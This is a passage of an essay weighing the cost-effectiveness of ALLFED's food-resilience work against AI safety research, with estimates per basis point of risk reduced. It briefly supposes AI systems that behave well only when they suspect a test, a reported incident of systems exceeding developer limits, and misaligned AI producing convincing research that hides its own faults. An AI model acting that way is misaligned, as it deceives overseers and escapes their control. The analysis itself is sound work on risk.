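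Some of this has changed. ALLFED is now an independent American charity and must file public accounts. According to a review that ALLFED contributed to, four of the ten most prolific authors on global catastrophic and existential risk are associated with it, but the number of papers does not measure their quality. In 2026, Denkenberger wrote that Sempere had recently said he respected ALLFED more.

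### Evidence that AI safety research would work

On the AI side, the cost of a basis point depends heavily on the share of bad outcomes that doubling all safety work would avert. Denkenberger and colleagues estimate that share at between 0.1% and 10%, with an average of 3%. With the other inputs at their averages, a basis point costs about $1.8 billion if the share is 0.1% and $18 million if it is 10%. Buhl's estimate for food falls well within that range.

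Researchers cannot measure this number directly, because they have no second world with twice as much safety research to compare with ours. They can test whether a method makes today's AI systems refuse dangerous requests or cheat less often, but they cannot yet test it on a system more capable than its supervisors. Such a system might behave well only when it suspects a test. Progress on today's systems is therefore real but indirect evidence about the risk that donors care about. The food researchers have a similar problem, since they can test how crops grow in a cold chamber but cannot test how a government would respond to a famine.

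The accidental hack of Hugging Face showed that even OpenAI, one of the richest developers, cannot reliably keep its systems within the limits it sets. That is a good reason to raise the estimate of the total risk. It could also be a reason to lower the share of that risk that more research would remove, if it means that years of work have not produced dependable controls. But researchers can learn from a real failure, and companies may now accept precautions they once considered too expensive. If the estimated risk doubled and the share that research could remove fell by half, the value of another dollar for research would stay the same.

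AI systems may eventually do much of the alignment research, which would reduce what a dollar spent on it buys today. Suppose people do 1,000 researcher-years of work before AGI arrives, and AI systems then add the equivalent of another 9,000. A researcher-year funded now would be a ten-thousandth of the total instead of a thousandth, and under logarithmic returns it would be worth a tenth as much.

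Money for computing time would lose less of its value, because it could pay for the automated research itself. Money for ways to check that research would also lose less, because an AI system with the wrong goals might produce convincing work that leaves the system's own faults in place, and people would need a way to notice.
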